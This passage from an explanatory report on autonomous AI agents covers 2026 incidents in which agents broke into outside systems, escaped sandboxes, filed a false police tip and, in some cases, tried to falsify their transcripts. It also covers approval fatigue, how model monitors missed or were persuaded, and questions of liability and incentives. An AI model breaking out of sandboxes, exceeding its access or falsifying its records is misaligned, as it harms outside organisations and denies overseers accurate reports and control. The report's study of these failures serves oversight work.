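The two explanations are compatible. An impossible task gives an agent a reason to exceed its limits, a gap in the sandbox lets it do so, and its training influences whether it does. OpenAI is addressing both the sandbox and the training, by strengthening its sandboxes and teaching models to stop when a task is broken. Anthropic moved from the first explanation towards the second as it gathered evidence, but still maintained that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

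None of these figures measures how likely an ordinary product is to exceed its authority. The count of four incidents in 481 million transcripts probably understates the rate among agents that could reach an outside system, because most of the transcripts likely came from settings where the agent could not. The 80% and 30% figures come from exercises that Anthropic designed to have no permitted solution. OpenAI's 100-fold reduction applies to one hacking test, and the remaining rate depends on how often the models misbehaved before. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

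That is reasonable for attacks as elaborate as the one on Hugging Face, but less so for smaller violations. Office work is full of missing files, blocked pages and forms that reject the right answer, and the spreadsheet agent tried to break out because it could not open some links. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes misconduct in other kinds of work, where models acting as autonomous agents sabotaged code and assisted fraud. An owner can reduce the risk by telling an agent exactly which systems it may use and letting it report that a task is impossible, since both measures changed Claude's behavior in Anthropic's reruns.

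## Can people supervise agents well enough, and who answers for them?

Clear limits help only if the agent stays within them, so someone also has to notice when it does not. People can approve each action in advance, watch the agent and interrupt it, or review its records afterwards.

Approval can stop a harmful email before the agent sends it. But it is slow, because the agent has to wait for an answer before each step. The reviewer also sees only one step at a time. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) deals with the harm an agent can cause by combining several permitted steps. For example, an agent might copy a customer list into a folder and, an hour later, share that folder with a supplier.

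A person watching an agent can see it drift from its task and stop it, but they have to keep watching for as long as it runs. This is reasonable for a few minutes. However, the runs in which Claude broke into real organisations' systems each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to Anthropic. The person also needs a way to stop the agent in time. Summer Yue could not stop hers from her phone while it deleted her email.

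Records of an agent's actions let a reviewer follow a whole run and look for patterns across thousands of others without slowing the agent down. The reviewer sees any harm only after it has happened, but may still be able to limit it by acting quickly.

### Approval fatigue

An agent can send its user hundreds of approval requests a day, nearly all of them harmless. The user learns that "yes" is almost always the right answer and stops reading closely, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Many requests are also hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

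Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of these requests are probably safe, so the high approval rate alone does not prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem willing to refuse when a request gives them a real choice.

Many users turn off approval requests. In June 2026, about 48% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that let almost any command run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that 13 of 16 participants used "Always Allow" just to get rid of the prompts, and three read them carefully.

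These habits make usage data harder to interpret. Anthropic's earlier study suggested that experienced users approve fewer individual steps because they now watch the work as it happens. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver.

### Experiments on human oversight

Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Some of that drop may have occurred because the people who reached 50 requests were those who clicked fastest. The testers were also working on projects that were not their own, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer with a live database.

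People did much better in an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. Participants who had to approve or reject every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

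Differences between the two experiments probably explain much of the gap. More than a third of the actions in Yan's experiment were overreach, and the requests described each one in plain language. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single dangerous command among many ordinary ones.

Yan also tested whether people do better if they set rules in advance. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. This group blocked only about 40% of the actions that went beyond the task. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of such actions. They felt about as much in control as the other participants.

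People also miss errors when they review finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied checks did not detect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the error in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

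A visible failure made participants more careful, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed a hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible one, but in only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but they fit the idea that a run of good results makes people less careful.

#### A day with 300 requests

To use invented numbers, suppose an agent asks its owner to approve 300 requests in a day, and one of them is harmful. Reading each request for 30 seconds would take the owner two and a half hours. An owner who approved them all unread would still make the right decision on 299 of them.

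Suppose also that the owner catches harmful requests at the rates in Anthropic's experiment, 17% for the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If the harmful request is equally likely to come at any point, the owner has a 7% chance of catching it (50/300 × 17% + 250/300 × 5%). Over 20 such days, the owner would approve about 19 harmful actions.

### How long recent incidents went unnoticed

The companies that build the strongest agents have also been slow to notice what their agents were doing:

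| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers | 11 July | 19 July | 8 days |
| The earliest of the three break-ins that Anthropic first disclosed | April | Late July | About 3 months |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | January | August | About 7 months |
| Claude sent a false murder tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days |

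Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, but decided that the test did not need to stop. An internal team had seen agents using the board a month earlier. The monitoring tool had worked, but staff misjudged the alert. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

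At Anthropic, the main problem was that nobody was reviewing most of the transcripts. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally had software review only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Anthropic began a wider review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That review missed the January incident, which Anthropic found in August while gathering transcripts for METR.

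The Philadelphia tip came from an automated test in which Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, carried out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms. A monitor that only checked Claude's actions against those instructions might have found nothing wrong. The police website flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, nine days after finding the tip, and that the department called the delay unacceptable.

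The affected organisations often could not have made up for the gap in supervision themselves. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that at least some of the organisations Claude broke into learned of it only when Anthropic told them, months after the earliest activity. Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own test was responsible.

### Models that watch models

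Developers now use models to monitor agents mainly because people cannot read everything the agents produce. When Anthropic widened its search to 481 million transcripts, a first filter left 9.2 million for Claude to review. Reading those at one minute each would take one person more than 75 years of full-time work.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews the agent's actions. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a dangerous action. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

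In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. It stopped 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers stopped only six that it had allowed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people in the two groups may have been doing different work, though, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in agents that run longer without interruption.

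Auto mode did worse on real cases of overreach. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that the company examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for instance, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends careful human review where mistakes would have serious consequences.

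At the error rates from that earlier test, auto mode would have an 83% chance of catching the harmful request in the invented day and would wrongly block about one of the other 299. The owner could easily review both requests. But if only one request in 30,000 were harmful, there would be about 120 false alarms for every harmful request, and the owner might well stop reading them too. Similarly, when Anthropic's monitors flagged faulty training tasks, human reviewers sometimes dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

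It is also unclear how much of the agent's reasoning a monitor should see. METR judged that a misbehaving agent would be much easier to catch with access to its notes. But when Anthropic tested its own incidents with a monitor that reads reasoning, the monitor missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation persuaded the monitor too. Auto mode, which does not see the reasoning, would have blocked two of the three main incidents. Using both kinds of monitor makes sense, since they fail in different ways.

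Anthropic's newest monitors can block actions as they happen, and the company reports that they reliably catch the behaviour seen in the break-ins. In tests, its blocking tools also stopped all the cases it disclosed in October, including the police tip, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. The results are encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about the incidents when it ran the tests, and the next failure may look different.

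A monitor also has to be out of the agents' reach. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into part of the company's cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, according to Axios. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Who is responsible for what an agent does?

An agent cannot pay compensation, so responsibility has to fall on people or organisations, possibly several at once. For example, more than one party contributed when the agent Ash reset its owner's email set-up. A researcher had made the request, the owner had given Ash unrestricted control of its machine, nobody had given it a tool for deleting a single email, and another company had trained the model that complied with the request. Shapira and colleagues also place responsibility with people and institutions,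 but regard how to divide it as unresolved.

The case for holding a user responsible is strongest when they gave the instruction, chose the agent's access or approved the harmful action. But approval is weak evidence that the user understood the action if the approval request showed only a line of code, or if it was the 200th request that day. Nearly every US state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which allows software to form a contract on someone's behalf even if no person reviewed what it did. An owner may therefore have to pay for something an agent bought without asking.

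An organisation that deploys an agent decides what the agent can access and who supervises it. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for its chatbot's false statement about refunds and rejected the idea that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling came from a small-claims body and does not bind other courts, but its reasoning would apply at least as well to an agent that issues refunds itself.

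Developers control the model's training, the default settings and the warnings to users. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, property damage and lost data without proving that the manufacturer was negligent. It does not cover data used for professional purposes, so a company that lost its customer database would have to rely on its contracts or other law.

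An add-on's maker is clearly at fault for secretly copying users' email, as the supplier of postmark-mcp did, but the victim may be unable to find the maker or recover any money. The EU directive can also apply to makers of faulty software components, but it exempts open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. That exemption could cover many free skills for OpenClaw.

Sometimes one company has several of these roles. Anthropic ran the test in which the model sent the false police tip, and it also developed the model and wrote the instructions, so there is little doubt that Anthropic should answer for the tip. Responsibility for the earlier break-ins is less clear, because Irregular built the exercises and Anthropic supplied the model. According to Lowenstein Sandler, neither company knew at the time that the internet connection was open.

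Official guidance specific to agents is at an early stage. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an initiative on agent standards that prioritises agents' identity, authorisation and security. In September, President Trump and the heads of large technology companies, including Anthropic, signed a self-policing agreement that Trump called "morally binding", according to The Pulse of NH. Fox 29's *Anthropic AI test generates fake homicide tip on Philly police website* reports that Philadelphia plans to explore further regulation at the local, state and federal levels.

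The Hugging Face break-in may help clarify who is legally responsible for what agents do. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, has sued OpenAI over the break-in, and OpenAI calls the lawsuit "completely without merit". Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed the company.

### Why fault is hard to trace

An agent that uses its owner's login can leave almost the same trace as the owner. If an OpenClaw agent sends a damaging email through its owner's Gmail account, the recipient sees only the owner's name. The owner may have asked for the email, or the agent may have misread a request. A hidden instruction or an add-on update may have caused it, or a thief may have used the owner's password. A different person or company could be responsible in each case.

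To tell them apart, an investigator needs the agent's full prompt, its tool calls, any approvals and the version of each add-on. These records may be spread across the owner's computer and several suppliers, and the agent may be able to change some of them. Ash deleted its own memory files when an impostor asked, and some of OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their transcripts. A reliable log therefore has to be kept where the agent cannot edit it.

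The organisation that caused the harm may also hold most of the evidence. In a letter to Anthropic on 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar (2026) complained that the company had not released the logs the office had requested, or answered its question about how often models used internally had acted outside their authorised containers. Anthropic has since released the transcript of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to give METR wide access to its records and staff. Both steps help, but the injured organisations still depend on Anthropic's cooperation.

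Even if an agent has its own identity, as Microsoft's Scout agents do, a log of its actions may not show why it acted. Lowenstein Sandler advises companies to check whether their contracts require AI suppliers to tell them when an incident in the supplier's systems reaches the company's systems. Such a clause would not have helped the organisations Claude broke into if they had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular.

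## Why do companies build and deploy autonomous agents despite the risks?

Most companies that deploy agents want to save working time. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) provides the best evidence of this, from a survey of people who build agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Its main results come from 86 survey responses about agents in regular use or in a pilot. Of the respondents who gave their reasons, 80% named higher productivity, 72% named fewer hours of human work, and only 12% named lower risk.

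The companies that develop the underlying models also build agents because they compete with one another, partly through published test scores, and because they hope agents will speed up their own research.

### Saving paid hours

A system that only advises still needs a person at every step. A researcher who uses a chatbot to make a table from 200 papers has to do all the copying, while an agent could return the finished table. In *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Yoshua Bengio (2025) argues that there is a "huge commercial incentive" to build agents because a system has to plan and pursue goals over a long period to replace some of the jobs people do. Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is a prominent critic of agents. He would prefer that developers put safety and useful science ahead of replacing jobs, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio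 warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*.

The companies' own statements also emphasise finished work. OpenAI defines an agent, in the passage quoted earlier, as a system that accomplishes tasks independently. Koray Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented Google's new model as one for coding, office work and cyber defence. At its developer conference, Google showed its Antigravity software building a computer operating system for less than $1,000. Teams of engineers would once have needed months to do this, according to Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*. However, Google was demonstrating a product it sells, and a buyer would also have to pay people to test and maintain the result.

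People who want to stop the development of superhuman AI give the same explanation. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of such systems, attributes companies' interest in agents to business sense and user demand.

The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed reported large savings. Their agents typically took minutes to respond but were still about ten times faster than people. One agent prepared clinicians' requests for insurance approval, and another helped engineers deal with system failures. The teams considered the cost of running a model negligible compared with the pay of doctors or senior engineers. The cost may not be negligible for the heaviest users, such as OpenAI's own researchers.

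Only 39% of the survey's respondents had compared their agent with ordinary software or with people doing the work. Of those, 83% preferred the agent. The main results cover only agents in use or in a pilot, so they leave out any company that tried an agent and abandoned it.

#### How much autonomy deployers grant

Companies gave most of these agents little autonomy. About 68% of the agents ran for ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, including 47% that ran for fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had set the sequence of tasks in advance. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

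Many of these systems are therefore closer to a fixed pipeline than to OpenClaw. The survey is strong evidence that companies want to automate work, but much weaker evidence that they need an agent with broad freedom to do it.

The teams limited their agents mainly because they did not trust them to work consistently. Technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of respondents, and governance was for only 3%. Some teams gave an agent read-only access, so it could write a report about a fault but not change the live system. Others released it only to their own employees, who could catch mistakes that would do more harm if customers found them. These limits also improve security, though 69% of the agents retrieved confidential data.

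Pan and colleagues found many respondents through professional networks and events on agents, so the sample probably leans towards well-informed teams. The survey is also a year old. Models have improved considerably since then, and companies may now let agents run for longer.

#### When dropping the human check pays

A company might stop having a person check an agent's work, even if it expects mistakes, because the checks can cost more than the mistakes they prevent. Suppose an employee who costs $60 an hour spends ten minutes checking each job, so each check costs $10. If the agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of jobs and the employee would catch every one, checking saves money only if the average mistake would cost the company more than $1,000. If the employee would catch only half of them, roughly the rate found in some experiments on oversight, the threshold rises to $2,000.

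A company can therefore have a sound financial reason to skip the check on small jobs. But this calculation includes only the company's own losses. If the agent harms someone outside the company, as OpenAI's agents harmed Hugging Face, the company may not have to pay for all of the damage, especially if the victim cannot determine who was at fault. It then has less reason to pay for supervision than it would if it had to cover all of the damage.

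### The debate over tools and agents

Researchers argued about whether AI should act or only advise long before companies could sell agents. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between AI that acts and AI that only advises. The forum post *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces this part of his critique.

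Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver may follow it, change the settings or ignore it. In his terms, a tool and an agent can start with the same calculation to find the action *A* that would maximise some measure *P*, given the available data. The tool then shows the user *A*, its likely effects and some alternatives, while the agent carries out *A*.

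Programmers can separate a calculation from the action that follows it, so Karnofsky thought they could usually choose to build a tool instead of an agent. He believed that even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, could work as a tool. He thought such a tool could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe" than an agent, and he considered it the right default picture of how AGI would work.

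According to *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute argued in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* that such a tool would be hard to build, and that it was not obviously the way people should or would develop AGI.

Gwern Branwen argued in his 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that agents would outcompete tool AIs, partly because they are faster. If a person accounts for half the time a trading program takes to reach each decision, the firm can't make the program more than twice as fast without removing the person. This follows from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can speed up when only one part of it improves. If the person accounts for a fraction *h* of the original time and the software becomes *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 ÷ (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster.

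With *h* at one half and software that is ten times faster, the process runs about 1.8 times as fast, and the person accounts for 91% of the remaining time. Each improvement in the software therefore increases the gain from removing the person. The trading firm Knight Capital suffered heavy losses from its software, and Gwern also warns that a firm with so few people in the process may struggle to find a fault before the losses mount.

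Gwern also argues that a system that can act learns more efficiently, because it can choose which data to examine, which experiment to run and how long to work on a question. For example, medical researchers who may stop a trial as soon as the result is clear often need far fewer patients than those who must recruit a fixed number. Gwern adds that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, since it can choose to only answer questions.

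#### What has happened since

Gwern was right about the demand for agents. The leading AI companies now sell agents, and many users remove the approval steps that slow them down. Gwern also expected human checkers to lose their skills and contribute little. The experiments in which people approved dangerous commands partly support this.

Speed matters in fewer jobs than the trading example suggests. In Pan and colleagues' survey, 66% of deployed agents could take minutes or longer to respond without causing a problem. A company that processes insurance requests overnight loses little if one of them waits until morning for a person. It still has to pay for that person's time, so in most offices the cost of labor is a stronger reason to remove people than the delay.

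The evidence on learning is mixed. Language models gain much of their ability by predicting existing text, without acting or choosing their own data. In a later note, Gwern acknowledges that GPT-3, an early language model trained this way, could imitate agents well. Developers have since added much more reinforcement learning, in which models learn from their own attempts. Bengio credits the reasoning models of 2024, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, with breaking through barriers in reasoning and programming. These models fit Gwern's prediction that systems would improve by choosing how much to compute.

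However, a customer can use a model trained through action simply as an adviser. For example, a model that learned to program by running thousands of tests can suggest code to a person who decides whether to use it. The benefits of learning through action are therefore a reason for developers to train models as agents, but not much of a reason for customers to deploy them as agents.

Gwern's claim that an agent can always match a tool depends on the agent learning when to do nothing. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could have stopped, but they didn't. An advisory tool with no access could at worst have recommended the attack.

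Part of Karnofsky's argument also still holds. In current agents, the model chooses each action and the harness, the software around the model, carries it out, so a developer can still easily separate the two steps. But this also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent. Anyone who can send text to a model and run its replies as commands can build an agent, even if the model's developer sells it as a chatbot.

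### Competition between companies and countries

A company that holds back an agent can lose customers to one that does not. Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said in a Financial Times interview published in late November 2026 that "being at the frontier is priority zero" (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). He also said that people were willing to switch platforms when they saw a better one (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*). If customers switch that easily, a company could lose them by delaying a release even briefly for safety tests.

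The rivalry has also changed what Google's researchers work on. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*, Google set up a team to catch up with Anthropic on coding tools and let some DeepMind employees use Anthropic's Claude Code. The newsletter Turing Post reports that Google moved John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, to its coding effort before he left for Anthropic. Citing the Financial Times, it adds that Google has disbanded the AlphaFold team and moved most of the original authors to Gemini projects. If so, competition over agents has drawn people away from one of the most successful specialised models.

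Some companies also press their own staff to use agents. Meta wanted agents to assist with 55% of code changes in certain groups by the end of 2025, according to TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*. For the first half of 2026, some of its teams expected 65% of engineers to use AI for more than three-quarters of the code they submitted. Such targets can increase agent use even where agents do not improve the work.

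Investors add to the pressure. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure. The Next Web reports that Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, acknowledged that AI revenues do not sustain the industry's capital spending. He said that self-improving AI was becoming a key part of the case for investment. This gives companies a reason to pursue more autonomy than their current customers ask for.

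Governments have encouraged the race. At a 2025 international AI summit in Paris, US Vice President JD Vance said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told the same summit that the biggest risk could be missing out. Even Bengio, who wants the race to slow down, expects Canadian companies to lose out if only the United States and China have the most powerful systems.

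Some leaders of these companies are unhappy about this. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes that commercial and geopolitical rivalries are overshadowing the technology's larger risks. In another issue of his newsletter, Clark reproduces a statement in which leaders at Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement suggests that they doubt any one company can slow down without losing ground, though signing it required much less of them than slowing down would have.

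Companies sometimes delay a release despite the competition. Google at first gave Argon only to selected cyber defenders because of its hacking ability, according to The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon*. Competition explains the development of more capable agents better than it explains loose internal security. A company can limit an agent's credentials without withholding a product from customers, though its engineers have to spend time on the restrictions.

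### What benchmarks reward

Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks used to compare models, give developers another reason to make agents work alone. Google's announcement of Argon emphasised its benchmark results, including its score on the Vals Index, which weights agents' scores in finance, coding, law and tax by each sector's share of US economic output. Argon scored 68.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 67.0% and GPT-6 Astra at 63.1%, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*. Argon also led AutomationBench, a test of complete business tasks, with 51.3%. Google raised the amount of text the model can produce at once from 64,000 tokens to a million so that it can work longer on hard problems.

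Scores like these can discourage an agent from asking for help. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, 20 of them with ambiguous instructions, and no user who can answer questions. An agent that completes the 80 clear tasks and stops to ask about the other 20 scores 80%. An agent that guesses on those 20 and is right half the time scores 90%. With a real owner to answer its questions, the cautious agent could have completed all 100 tasks, while the other would have made ten mistakes, some perhaps irreversible. A developer who trained or selected models on this score would favour the agent that guesses.

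The evidence for this effect is indirect. Developers advertise high scores, but this does not show how much the scores influence their designs. Claude Code asks more questions as tasks become more complex, so at least one leading developer has preserved this behaviour in a product.

Benchmarks probably have less influence on the companies that deploy agents. Fifteen of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed did not use a formal set of test tasks. They relied on expert opinion, users' feedback and comparisons between versions, partly because public benchmarks rarely match the work of a particular insurer or bank. Buyers can still compare agents' performance on tasks much more easily than their safety, because most products in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* had no published results from internal safety tests.

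### Speeding up the developers' own research

AI companies also want agents to help build better AI. When each generation of systems helps create the next, this is called recursive self-improvement. Good researchers are scarce and expensive. Meta reportedly offered them signing bonuses of $100 million, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. In the same article, Tom Davidson of the non-profit Forethought Research suggests that fewer than 100 people may be driving the biggest advances in AI. A company with an agent as good as one of these people could run thousands of copies of it.

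OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has set a goal of building a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, as Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reports. This goal requires autonomy, because an assistant that waited for a person to choose every experiment would not meet it.

#### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems because this speeds up its work. It reports that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's production systems, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent estimated that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic acknowledges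 that these figures probably overstate the real gain, since more code is not necessarily better code.

*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of Anthropic in autumn 2026 found model abilities improving about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of this speedup, with some uncertainty, to AI's contribution to research.

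Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to the research. The company has told investors that it may reach this threshold imminently. Ajeya Cotra argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that it already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation.

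Using AI to speed up AI research does not necessarily make the acceleration self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), using what it calls a very rough model, estimates that self-sustaining acceleration would require research productivity to rise by more than 15% for each point an AI model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold over those 16 points to reach the threshold. Even if AI had made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate, the gain would be only about 9% a point, because 1.09¹⁶ is roughly 4.

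#### Google DeepMind's findings

The most direct evidence against a large speed-up is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026). AI had written more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but the company found no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole.

About 88% of code changes still needed a person to guide the agent repeatedly or contribute to the work, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Staff delegated 11.9% of changes entirely to an agent in September, up from 7.5% in April, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). People checked even these changes before release and remained essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and diagnosing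 training problems.

Amdahl's law can explain how AI could write most of the code without greatly speeding up the research. Suppose that writing code takes 30% of the time in a research project, and agents make that part four times as fast. The whole project then runs about 1.3 times as fast, and even instant coding would raise this only to about 1.4. Companies gain little in this example because people still do the rest of the work. Gwern used the same law to explain why companies would remove people from a process.

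DeepMind based its conclusion partly on a survey of 12 senior staff and partly on an internal index of 92 tests. The index rose by 0.118 points a month after 1 April 2026, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data are compatible with a modest speed-up or with none. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more investment and computing power.

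Google's leaders have been more enthusiastic in public. In the same month, its co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement, with Gemini models helping create their successors. In the November interview, Kavukcuoglu called self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains.

Kavukcuoglu's statement and the October report could both be correct. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and agents may have contributed more to the later ones than to Argon. AI can also help improve a model without changing the overall pace enough for 92 tests to detect. But news reports of the interview include no measurement of the effect, and Kavukcuoglu has a commercial reason to emphasise it. The October report is stronger evidence for the period it covers, especially since its main finding does not help Google sell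 agents.

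## Do autonomous agents do scientific work better than simpler tools?

The answer depends on the task. In 2026, agents solved famous mathematical problems and drafted research papers faster than people could check them. But specialised models are still far better at some narrow problems, such as predicting protein shapes, and agents make basic mistakes when interpreting evidence.

### AlphaFold and other simpler tools

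A protein is a chain of chemical units called amino acids. The chain folds into a shape that largely determines what the protein does. Measuring the shape in a laboratory can take months. AlphaFold, a specialised model from Google DeepMind, predicts the shape from the order of the amino acids.

AlphaFold's developers had one defined problem, predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, and a good way to measure success. Every two years, the organisers of a contest called CASP give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have measured but not yet published. In 2020, AlphaFold's predictions had a median score of 92.4 out of 100, close to the accuracy of laboratory measurements. The developers could also train the model on more than 100,000 shapes that laboratories had already measured.

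AlphaFold needs very little access. It compares a new protein sequence with databases of known proteins, which a laboratory can download in advance, so it can run without an internet connection or anyone's login. AlphaFold cannot act on its predictions, though a wrong one can waste a researcher's time.

Each prediction also comes with an estimate of how reliable each part of it is, so researchers know when to use another method. In Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the company's research agent Co-Scientist, says he wants the same from agents. Nobody has yet worked out how to get agents to produce reliable confidence estimates for open-ended research.

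Researchers who use AlphaFold themselves choose which protein to study and decide what its shape means for a disease. They often start from the public database of more than 200 million predicted shapes.

Some simpler tools can also run unattended for long periods. Google DeepMind calls its AlphaEvolve system an agent, but its overall procedure is closer to a fixed pipeline. A person supplies a problem written as code and a rule for scoring solutions. Language models write many candidate programs, the software keeps those with the highest scores, and the models write new versions of them. AlphaEvolve has helped design Google's AI chips and helped the mathematician Terence Tao solve several open problems. It depends on a good scoring rule, which is harder to write for physical materials. Someone still has to make and test a high-scoring catalyst to find out whether it works.

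### Results in mathematics

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air flow. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly could reach infinite speed in a finite time, at which point the equations would stop describing it. In September 2026, OpenAI published a proof, found by about 10,000 agents in 88 hours, that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

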